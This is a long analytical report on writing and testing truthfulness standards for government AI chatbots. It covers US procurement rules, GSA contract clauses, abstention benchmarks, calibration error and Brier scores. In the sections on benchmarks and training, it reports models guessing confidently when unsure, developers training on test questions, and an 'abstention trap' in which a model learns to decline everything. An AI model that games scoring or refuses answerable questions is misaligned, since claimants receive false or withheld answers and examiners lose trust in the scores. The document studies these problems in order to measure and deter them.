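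Reliability and relevance can conflict. Suppose the office required the invented benefits assistant to put a link in every answer. Two examiners would count the same number of links, so the rule is reliable, but it is barely relevant because the linked page might not support the answer. A rule that answers must be "fair to the evidence" is highly relevant to a claimant, but two examiners could easily mark the same answer differently. Most of the work of writing a truthfulness standard is turning phrases like "fair to the evidence" into something examiners can count that still shows whether the evidence supports the answer.

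ISAE 3000 also requires the criteria to be available to the people who will rely on the report, but auditors don't have to reveal their tests in advance. A company that knew which invoices its auditor planned to check could tidy up only those.

### The American rule

The US government already has a written truthfulness rule for the AI it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". OMB's director, Vought (2025), quotes both principles in the memorandum that implements the order, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

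Under the "truth-seeking" principle, a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under the "ideological neutrality" principle, it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer mustn't deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

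The truth-seeking principle is relevant because a person asking about a benefit needs to know whether the rules settle the question. Most of the principle is also easy to understand, although it is hard to see how an answer about a savings limit would prioritise scientific inquiry.

It is much less reliable. Two examiners could grade America.gov's answer about the newborn hepatitis B shot differently. One might look only at the CDC's newest fact sheets, find that they agree with each other, and pass the answer. The other might treat the court order as reliable information, find a contradiction, and fail it. The principle does not define "reliable information" or specify who decides what counts.

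The principle is also incomplete. It requires a model to admit doubt where the evidence is weak, but not to answer plainly where the evidence is strong. A chatbot could meet the uncertainty requirement by ending every reply with "this may be uncertain", without helping users. The principle covers sycophancy only if an examiner reads it into "objectivity".

The order's wording on truth-seeking doesn't obviously favour any side, but the order as a whole is less neutral. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the agendas it is meant to keep out. An examiner whose only example of bias comes from one side of politics will probably look harder for that kind than for others.

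### What vendors must supply

M-26-04 dates from 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to put the two principles into every new solicitation or order for a large language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts before extending them. Agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of matters such as training, known risks and test scores
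- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

A vendor can supply all four without testing whether its model admits uncertainty. A card often includes test scores, but the developer chooses which ones.

The evidence an examiner would most want is optional. An agency may ask what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, and what standing instructions the model has for handling incomplete or contradictory information. It may also ask for scores comparing the model's honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using matched pairs of political questions. Vought suggests that agencies may want more documentation for chatbots the public uses, but leaves the decision to them.

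An agency can therefore comply with the memorandum even if nobody has measured the quality it is meant to secure. Crowell & Moring call the guidance relatively limited, since it requires information from vendors and doesn't prohibit any particular model. Its one strong sanction is that agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which helps them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure.

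The memorandum exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies needn't apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should still check those models before use. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. An assurance office has good reason to write its own criteria, because certificates based on M-26-04 could outlast the memorandum.

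### The contract clause, from March to October

The General Services Administration's (GSA's) contract terms largely determine how the principles work in practice. GSA published a draft clause on 6 March 2026, a revised draft on 17 June and the final version on 28 September. The final clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which let GSA use it before completing a formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the rulemaking will follow, with another public comment period, so the wording could change again.

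The clause applies when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The March text is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Mondaq (2026) compares the June draft with the final clause, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes much of the final wording.

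| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system is truthful | Contractor must ensure that the model is truthful | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, plus a duty to acknowledge uncertainty |
| Neutrality | Neutral, nonpartisan tool; names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma | Neutral, nonpartisan tool; no partisan bias through training data or instructions | No separate duty |
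| Disclosure of the government's benchmarks | No obligation | Only if biased AI is the stated ground for action against the contractor | Unclear |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA dropped the neutrality duty but kept some related provisions on testing and documentation. The government still "reserves the right" to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. On request, contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), although the clause no longer lists those principles.

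The contractor no longer has an explicit duty to make the model "truthful", but the government can still test for truthfulness, and the contractor must report within seven days any material change that degrades it. A contractor whose model failed such a test could reply that it had made reasonable efforts. The sentence on uncertainty can be read as requiring the model to acknowledge uncertainty, or as requiring only reasonable efforts to build a model that does. Mondaq treats the whole sentence as a single duty of reasonable efforts.

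People who use a chatbot depend on its answers, so an assurance office can't certify it as truthful on the basis of the contractor's effort. A compliance auditor could check that effort by reading the contractor's plans and test records.

The accounts of the final clause don't settle whether GSA has to disclose its benchmarks, the questions and scoring rules it uses in its tests. The March draft didn't require it to. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe the narrow exception added in June. FedScoop quotes the final clause's right to test but reports no duty to disclose the tests. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a lawyers' guide published after the clause took effect, covers notice deadlines in detail but doesn't mention benchmarks. Contractors may still have a right to see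 the tests, but they would be unwise to count on it.

### Objections to the clause, and some replies

Critics most often object that nobody knows what the political terms mean. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Commenting on the March draft, the law firm Baker Botts noted that state laws increasingly require companies to test for demographic bias, and that the government might treat those tests as prohibited ideology. In August a coalition of civil-liberties groups, including EPIC (2026), urged GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles.

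Some cases would be easy to judge. If someone asks the benefits assistant for a payment date and it gives an opinion on whether claimants deserve the money, that opinion is unsolicited and ideological. But if someone asks why a benefit was created and the answer mentions racial discrimination at the time, examiners would disagree about whether this is history or ideology, and the clause gives them no way to decide.

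McSherry thinks the government should test for bias, but she worries that officials could label some content "ideological" and then refuse to work with the company that produced it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees a similar risk in the remaining language on accuracy and objectivity, because an administration with a political agenda could interpret it broadly. He also thinks the final version leaves less room for this than the drafts did. Even without an order, a company might still adjust its model to what it guesses officials want, because the government can suspend the model at any time.

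The software industry objected to secret tests. BSA, a trade group, wanted GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards", and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked it to disclose how it would evaluate models against the principles. But there is a good reason for some secrecy. A developer that has the questions can train its model to answer them well without improving its other answers, so the score would mean very little.

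An assurance office is justified in hiding its test questions, but not its criteria. Schools publish the syllabus and past papers and keep only the next exam secret. The office could publish its criteria, scoring rules, list of sources and some sample questions, then release each set of questions after retiring it. A supplier that fails should also see the answers the examiners marked wrong, because it can't otherwise challenge a mistake. Showing those answers would use up some questions, so the office would have to keep writing new ones.

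Contractors also object to being held responsible for other companies' models. Many build services on these models, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that they can't guarantee the models' neutrality. Legal 500 warns that contractors may be responsible under the final clause even for models they don't control. The objection is fair for a model's training but weaker for the documents a chatbot searches and the instructions it follows, which a contractor often controls. A standard should therefore apply to the finished system, and the report should identify where each fault came from.

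The hardest objection to answer is that the buyer is also the judge. Any government has to check what it buys, and relying on the seller's own tests would be worse. A buyer can reject a chatbot for its price or tone without harming anyone else, but when a government calls a chatbot untruthful, other agencies and the public may rely on that finding. The administration making the finding may also have strong views on subjects people ask the chatbot about, such as vaccines or elections. GSA could keep its right to test as a customer while an independent office wrote the public standard and issued the public finding.

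### Certification and complaints

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al.) proposes certification bodies to evaluate a system before people use it and adjudication bodies to rule on particular statements afterwards. Both could apply the standard that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods.

Certification can find faults that users would never notice. A parent who reads a confident but false answer about the hepatitis B shot sees no reason to complain. But examiners have to guess in advance what people will ask, and a system can change after they test it.

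Adjudicators rule on real statements that somebody disputes. They can spend weeks on one statement, hear experts and give reasons that guide later cases. But they see only the answers people complain about, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of a chatbot's output. An organised campaign could also flood them with complaints about a single topic.

An assurance office would do best to combine testing with adjudication of complaints. If adjudicators ruled that a chatbot should have mentioned a court order suspending a policy, the examiners could add similar cases to the next round of tests. The people who hear complaints shouldn't be those who certified the system, because they would have to admit their own mistake to uphold a complaint.

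Under the political capture that Evans and colleagues warned about, a truthfulness standard could even force AI systems to state falsehoods. If a government controls the body that decides what is true, a system has to repeat the official line to pass, even when that line is false.

When America.gov quoted both of the CDC's positions on vaccines and autism, it accurately reported what the agency's pages said, although large studies have found no link. But if a standard treated agency pages as the final word on science, an agency could change which answer counted as correct by editing a page, or make a settled question look open by adding a contradictory one, without anyone openly ordering a lie.

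The standard therefore has to separate an agency's authority over its own rules from its authority over facts. A benefits agency's current guidance is good evidence of how that agency applies its savings limit, subject to the law and the courts. A health agency's page is good evidence of what the agency recommends, but its claims about what causes autism are only as reliable as the research behind them, so the examiners should consult that research.

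### Testing DeepSeek for state narratives

A 2025 US government test shows how difficult it is to judge political truthfulness fairly, even when the concern is legitimate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison.

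A government agency would want to know this before using such a model. A plausible cause is that Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A model that repeats any state's false account of an event should fail a truthfulness test.

But a set of questions about Chinese state narratives can detect only those narratives. The American models could have done well on it and still repeated American official claims that are just as false. The examiner also belonged to a government that competes with China in AI, and the comparison favoured American companies. None of this shows that the finding was wrong, but it gives a sceptical reader in a third country reason to want more evidence.

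An assurance office could write matched questions about several governments, including its own. If one question is about deaths that Beijing has played down, another should be about deaths that Washington or London has played down. Historians from outside those governments could supply the answers with their sources. The examiners should also score "inaccurate" and "misleading" separately. They can check accuracy against a record, but whether an answer is misleading often depends on what it emphasises or leaves out, and examiners will disagree about that more often.

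A truthfulness standard must also distinguish reporting a claim from endorsing it. The sentence "China's government describes the policy as voluntary" may be accurate even if the policy is not voluntary. A standard that penalised every mention of an official position would make a chatbot less informative without making it more truthful.

### When a question is contested

People can disagree about a question that the evidence settles. If examiners excluded every disputed question, any group could make a fact untestable by disputing it. Donald Trump disputes the result of the 2020 election, for example, but federal assessments found no fraud large enough to change it. An examiner should expect the chatbot to report that finding, and should count a refusal to discuss past elections as a failure to answer.

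The evidence can also leave a question open when nobody is arguing about it, as with the charity's gift. The benefits assistant should still say that the guidance doesn't settle the point.

A question of value, such as whether a benefit ought to be higher, has no answer that an examiner could mark as right. The assistant can describe the main positions and who holds them, and examiners can check those descriptions, but they shouldn't score the assistant on which position it prefers.

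Political pressure would do the most damage when examiners sort the questions. Two examiners could independently sort each question before the test and write down the evidence for their decisions. If they disagreed, a panel from outside the government could decide. If the panel couldn't agree, the office would leave the question out of the score and publish how many questions it had left out and on which topics. If it left out many questions on one topic, readers would know that the certificate shows little about that topic.

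### The federal sentence as five criteria

The truth-seeking principle contains most of what a standard needs, but packs it into a few abstract words. An office could rewrite it like this:

| Criterion | Measure | Source of the right answer | Rule for contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support.** Every factual claim follows from a listed source that is in force that day | Share of claims that the sources support | A published list of sources, checked on the day of the test | Score what the evidence settles; the answer must attribute any other claim to whoever makes it |
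| **Confidence.** Words such as "probably" match how often the answers are right | Calibration | Answers on which two examiners agreed while working separately | Leave out questions that have no settled answer |
| **Gaps.** The system admits when the sources leave a question open, and answers when they settle it | Share of open questions it answers flatly, and share of settled questions it declines | The examiners' written decisions, made before the test | Missing evidence makes a question open; disagreement alone doesn't |
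| **Conflicts.** When sources disagree, the system follows the one that takes precedence and mentions the conflict | Share of known conflicts it reports correctly | A published order of precedence, such as a court order over a fact sheet | If neither source takes precedence, the answer must give both |
| **Consistency.** The substance stays the same whoever asks and whatever they hope to hear | Share of matched pairs of questions whose answers differ in substance | A comparison of the two answers, with no answer key | Applies in full, including to questions of value |

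The standard tests "truthful" as support and "objectivity" as consistency. It has separate criteria for the federal words "incomplete" and "contradictory" because they call for different answers. It also adds a criterion for confidence, since a system can acknowledge uncertainty and still get the degree of uncertainty wrong.

The consistency criterion is especially useful on political topics because the examiners don't need to agree on the truth. They can ask the same question twice, posing first as a supporter of a policy and then as an opponent, and compare the answers. This test isn't sufficient alone, because a chatbot that told everyone the same falsehood would pass.

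Each criterion needs its own limit, which the office should publish before testing. The gaps criterion needs two, one on how many open questions a chatbot answers and one on how many settled questions it declines. In the invented example, version A answered 80% of the open questions and declined none of the settled ones, while version B answered 10% of the open questions and declined 7.5% of the settled ones. With a limit only on answering open questions, an agency could get a certificate for a chatbot that declined everything.

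Most of the political risk lies in the list of sources and their order of precedence. Someone could make the standard reward an official falsehood by moving a compliant agency's web page to the top of the list, without changing the measures. The office should publish a draft of the list for comment, give a reason for each ranking and announce any change before it takes effect. It should also check the old questions against both the old and new lists, so that readers can see which correct answers have changed.

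## Testing honesty about uncertainty

Two of the five criteria, on confidence and on gaps in the sources, concern what a chatbot does when it could be wrong. Examiners can test both with one set of questions, as long as some of the questions can't be answered from the sources.

### Writing the questions

For the invented benefits assistant, the examiners would write three kinds of question. Answerable questions have an answer in the guidance, such as how long a person has to appeal. A question is unanswerable if the guidance doesn't cover the point, as with gifts from charities; if the person has left out a fact that the answer depends on, such as their income; or if the question rests on a mistake, such as asking when a benefit that doesn't exist will arrive. A question is contradictory if two current pages disagree on the answer and neither takes precedence.

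AbstentionBench, published in 2025, is a large collection of this sort. It covers six reasons a question may be unanswerable, and each of its datasets also contains answerable questions, so a model can't score well by declining every question. The sample in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) has 8,220 questions, of which 3,678 (44.7%) are unanswerable.

An office could also pair individual questions. The guidance might settle whether a gift from a relative counts as income but not cover gifts from charities. If the examiners ask about both in the same words, the assistant can't pass the test by recognising the style of a trick question.

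The chatbot's logs are the best source of questions, because real people leave things out and get the names of benefits wrong. Artificial questions are quicker to produce but tidier. *EARS* (2026), a paper on AI agents that explain why they decline a task, warns that artificially altered questions may not reflect what users ask or why a particular system can't answer.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tried to reduce this problem. They had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, with phrasing based on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit. Each question has an official answer, though, so the test can show when a model declines needlessly but not when it answers a question it should have declined.

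### Agreeing on the right responses

Examiners should write down the right response to each question before they see any replies, because a fluent guess can look acceptable. For an answerable question, they record the answer and the details a reply must include.

The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, uses a similarly strict rule. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), assessors rate a reply as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Many of the "inaccurate" replies answered part of the question. An office should record those separately, because a partial answer usually does less harm than a false one.

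Examiners have to decide what counts as declining to answer an unanswerable question, and published tests differ on this. Majithia and colleagues count a reply as an answer if it answers and then adds a disclaimer or suggests consulting an expert. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) can count a reply with enough caveats as an abstention. Suppose a reply says that a gift from a charity probably doesn't count as income, but that the guidance doesn't mention charities. The two rules could easily classify this reply differently, but it should pass a truthfulness test.

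The right responses also go out of date. Majithia and colleagues expect theirs to do so almost immediately, since gov.uk changes constantly. An office should save a copy of the guidance on the day of the test and grade the replies against that copy.

### Collecting and grading the replies

Examiners put each question to the chatbot through its public interface, in a new conversation, and keep the whole reply, noting any percentages and hedging words. Asking the chatbot afterwards for a percentage confidence would make scoring easier, but claimants would never see that number, so a chatbot could express no uncertainty to the public and still do well on the test.

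A language model can do the first round of grading when there are thousands of replies. Majithia and colleagues used a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, to split each reply into separate claims and check them against the official answer. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the reply's claims that the official answer supports, and *R* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the official answer, capped at 1. For example, if the official answer contains eight facts and supports eight of a reply's ten claims, *P* is 0.8, *R* is 1 and the score is about 0.89.

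People then have to check the grading. Majithia and colleagues compared the grading of a sample of 100 outputs with human judgements. They report that the fact checks agreed closely with those judgements, and that their abstention detector wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention.

Their average score of 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku still looks odd. To get that score, the official answers must have supported at least about 77% of its claims, but its replies made about 17 more claims than the official answers contained. Unless many of those claims overlapped, the grading model probably counted too many as supported. The length of the replies may be part of the reason. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models used as graders sometimes pass long, wrong answers, even in mathematics.

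An office should therefore have two people grade a random sample of replies, plus some extra abstentions and long replies, without seeing the model's grades. If the two people disagree, the grading rule is probably unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the model, they should regrade that kind of reply by hand.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The statistician Philip Dawid defined this in 1982 using the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

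Suppose version B of the benefits assistant attached a percentage to each of its 760 answers and used only three different ones (these numbers are invented, like the earlier ones):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 480 | 96% | 1 point |
| 80% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 10 points |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 66.7% | 6.7 points |

Calibration error is the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of answers:

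calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*c* − *r*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a band, *N* is the total number of answers, *c* is the stated confidence and *r* is the share that were right. Version B's calibration error is (500 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.067)/760, or 29/760, about 3.8 percentage points. Version A's stated confidence is 95% on all 960 of its answers, and 720 of them (75%) are right, so its calibration error is 20 percentage points.

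The formula doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, so an office should report that too. In all three bands, B was right more often than its stated confidence implied, which is safer for claimants than overconfidence.

A's overconfidence would have been much harder to see without the unanswerable questions. A's stated confidence was 95%. It was right on 90% of the 800 answerable questions, so its calibration error there was only 5 points, but it was wrong on all 160 of the unanswerable questions that it answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that judging whether an answer is right and judging whether a question can be answered are separate problems. Developers often have a model decline when its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold, but that confidence is a poor guide to whether the question has an answer. An office should report results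 for the two kinds of question separately.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, grades every answer individually:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

The stated confidence *f* is a number between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer stated at 95% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025, which is 361 times as much. B's total is 52.85, which divided by 760 gives a score of about 0.070. A's total of 218.4 gives about 0.228. A chatbot that always said "50%" would score 0.25, so A's stated confidence is barely more useful than that.

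Neither calibration error nor the Brier score is enough without a count of wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error. Its Brier score would also be perfect. Readers who ignored the stated confidence would still come away with a false answer, so it is often better for the model not to answer.

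### Why ordinary tests encourage guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an advanced open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage models to guess when they are unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with even a 1% chance of being right can expect a higher score from guessing than from admitting uncertainty. Developers choose training methods and finished models partly by these scores, so they tend to select for guessing.

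In one review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four others. It also reports that some developers train models on benchmark questions, so the scoring can shape the models' behaviour more directly. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, gives no credit for a reply without the right number, so a model trained on it gains nothing from admitting doubt.

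This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can also learn to make things up in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word, even if the training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Better scoring could help later training remove these errors, but it wouldn't stop them from arising.

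Their remedy is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence required, and to give nothing for declining. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points if it answers. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so guessing below the required confidence no longer pays. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the 2026 version gives 3.)

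| Required confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Version A | Version B | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 720 | 700 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 480 | 640 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | 520 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −1,440 | 160 | 0 |

At a required confidence of 75%, A's 720 right answers and 240 wrong ones cancel out, so A scores the same as a chatbot that refuses every question. The earlier break-even point between A and B, a penalty of one ninth, corresponds to a required confidence of only 10%, which is too low for advice about benefits.

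The penalties also show whether stated confidence is useful for deciding which questions to decline. When the required confidence was 75%, B's 60 answers at 60% confidence earned 40 points and lost 60, so B would have scored 540 if it had declined those questions. A couldn't improve this way because it stated 95% confidence for every answer, right or wrong.

### Should the chatbot know the penalty?

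Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and hold back otherwise. In their 2026 paper, they test the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

The first test compared two OpenAI models without mentioning a penalty. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy therefore puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many mistakes. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% right against o4-mini's 20.2%.

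In a second experiment, each of four models answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each wrong answer. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved both scores. The other three models followed the same pattern.

These results support the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. They also suggest that stating the penalty isn't enough. When the question included a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

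Claimants don't tell a chatbot how confident it needs to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that search a set of documents before they answer, and some of its questions are about information deliberately left out of those documents. A wrong answer loses four points, which corresponds to a required confidence of 80%, but the systems aren't told this. They receive only the question, so the test measures how each product behaves as sold.

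An assurance office should do the same, because it is certifying the finished service. It should still publish the penalty in its standard, so that an agency can write the chatbot's standing instructions accordingly. The examiners could also run some questions with the penalty stated. If the chatbot declines properly only when the penalty is stated, it can hold back when told to, and its standing instructions are probably at fault.

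### Scores from 2026

The latest scores come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released in October 2026. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. *Beyond Confidence* also reproduces the instruction given to the model being tested, which is to give just the answer, or to say that it doesn't know or needs more context, because saying so is better than a wrong answer. The models answer from memory, without searching, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

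The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses one point and the confidence required to answer is 50%. Anthropic used the same kind of net score in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

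Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The other figures for these two models follow approximately from the published ones, and the last row applies a penalty of 3 points:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 37% | about 10% |
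| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| **Net score** | **54** | **46** |
| Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points | about 45 | about 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than the other model, but it gives wrong answers to about two thirds of the rest. The models' scores are only eight points apart when a wrong answer loses one point, but the gap would be more than 40 points at the 75% confidence threshold that an office might require for advice on benefits. An agency that chose by accuracy would pick Claude Fable 5.1, which makes over four times as many mistakes.

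Earlier results had a similar pattern. In a table from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but third on the net score. Scores from the older versions aren't comparable with current ones because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

The company keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers trained their models on the published questions. Developers would have more reason to do so if an office's certificates affected contracts.

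These scores describe a model on its own, not a finished chatbot, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's results show how much test conditions can matter. In Artificial Analysis (2025), it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at the test's launch, 28%, meaning it declined or only partly answered nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. When Majithia and colleagues gave it questions about British government services with a basic instruction, it declined 0.38% of them, which is less than their detector's error rate. Of their 11 models, only Kimi-K2-Instruct declined often enough for its refusals to be distinguished from detector errors.

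The questions must explain part of the difference, since those about government services all had an official answer and many were probably easier. But Claude 4.5 Haiku answered almost all of them even though it had no access to gov.uk during the test. A benefits agency that saw only the model's low hallucination rate would have expected it to be more cautious.

### Turning "probably" into a number

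Few chatbots attach a percentage to their answers, so examiners usually have to score words such as "probable" instead. They could use a fixed table to convert each word into a range, such as the one for American intelligence analysts, in which "probable" means 55–80%. Examiners would then work out what share of the answers given with that word were right. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is zero if that share falls inside the range, and otherwise is the distance to the nearest edge.

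This makes the test more lenient. Suppose version B had written "almost certainly", "very likely" and "likely" instead of 95%, 80% and 60%. It was right 96%, 90% and 66.7% of the time, which is within the bands for those words, so its error would drop from 3.8 points to zero. Version A would still be 20 points below the bottom of the band for "almost certainly". A table can therefore distinguish A from B but would miss smaller faults, and an office shouldn't compare a score based on words with one based on percentages.

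The table also depends on claimants reading the words as analysts do. The office could check this by showing a few hundred people some of the chatbot's replies and asking how many out of 100 such answers they would expect to be right. If most people take "probably" to mean about 90%, the examiners should use 90%, because claimants will act on the answer. If half say 60% and the other half say 90%, no single number represents both readings, and the chatbot would be clearer if it wrote "about seven times out of ten". Kalai and colleagues warn that explicit probabilities can sound unnatural, but a claimant deciding whether to spend a gift may still prefer them to ambiguous wording.

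Examiners also have to assign a confidence level to statements with no hedge. Most readers would take "The gift doesn't count as income" as close to certain. If the examiners treat such statements as 95% confident, version A's Brier score is 0.228, and at 99% it rises to 0.245. The office has to set this level before the test, or it could change the result afterwards without changing any grades.

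A chatbot can also express doubt by being less specific. Saying that a payment will come "in early May" may be more honest than saying it will come on 4 May. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves out such cases. The examiners could grade the vaguer reply as right but incomplete if the guidance doesn't give the exact date.

### Calibrated overall but not for everyone

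Good calibration on average can hide a serious fault for one group. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 900 are right. Its calibration error is zero. But 800 of the answers went to employees, and 760 of those were right, or 95%. The other 200 went to self-employed people, whose rules are more complicated, and only 140 were right, or 70%. The chatbot overstates its confidence to self-employed people by 20 points. (These numbers are invented too.)

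Examiners can tell whether a model serves some groups worse than others only if they know which group each question belongs to. Majithia and colleagues attached an imagined person to every question, with an age group, level of education, digital literacy, profession, household income and part of the United Kingdom. Such labels would help explain an uneven result like Claude 4.5 Haiku's. Its median score was 0.92 but its mean was 0.87, so a minority of its replies were much worse than the rest. An agency would need to know if those replies went mostly to people with low digital literacy, who may find it hardest to check an answer.

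An office can't check every combination. Majithia and colleagues used categories that allow 2,700 combinations and tested the models on 7,355 questions, an average of fewer than three per combination. The examiners should choose a few groups before the test, such as those who face the most complicated rules or have the most to lose from a wrong answer, and write enough questions for each group. If they choose the groups after seeing the results, they will probably find one that, by chance, looks badly served.

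Questions from different groups may also differ in difficulty. A chatbot that is right less often for self-employed people, whose rules are harder, isn't necessarily dishonest with them. If it is right on 70% of their questions and states 70% confidence in those answers, it is well calibrated. The office should report both accuracy and calibration for each group, because an agency would fix low accuracy by improving the sources and poor calibration by changing how the chatbot expresses doubt.

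### A chatbot that hedges everything

Penalties for wrong answers give a developer a reason to make a chatbot too cautious. One that declines every question never loses a point, and at a required confidence of 90% it would beat version A by 1,440 points.

Developers run into this problem during training. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model learns early that declining to answer is safe. In one setting, the model soon declined everything. Existing methods that reward abstention also tended to reduce accuracy considerably. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward seems to matter a great deal.

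Finished models also vary widely. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the subject correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama was wrong 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often, without giving fewer correct answers. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%.

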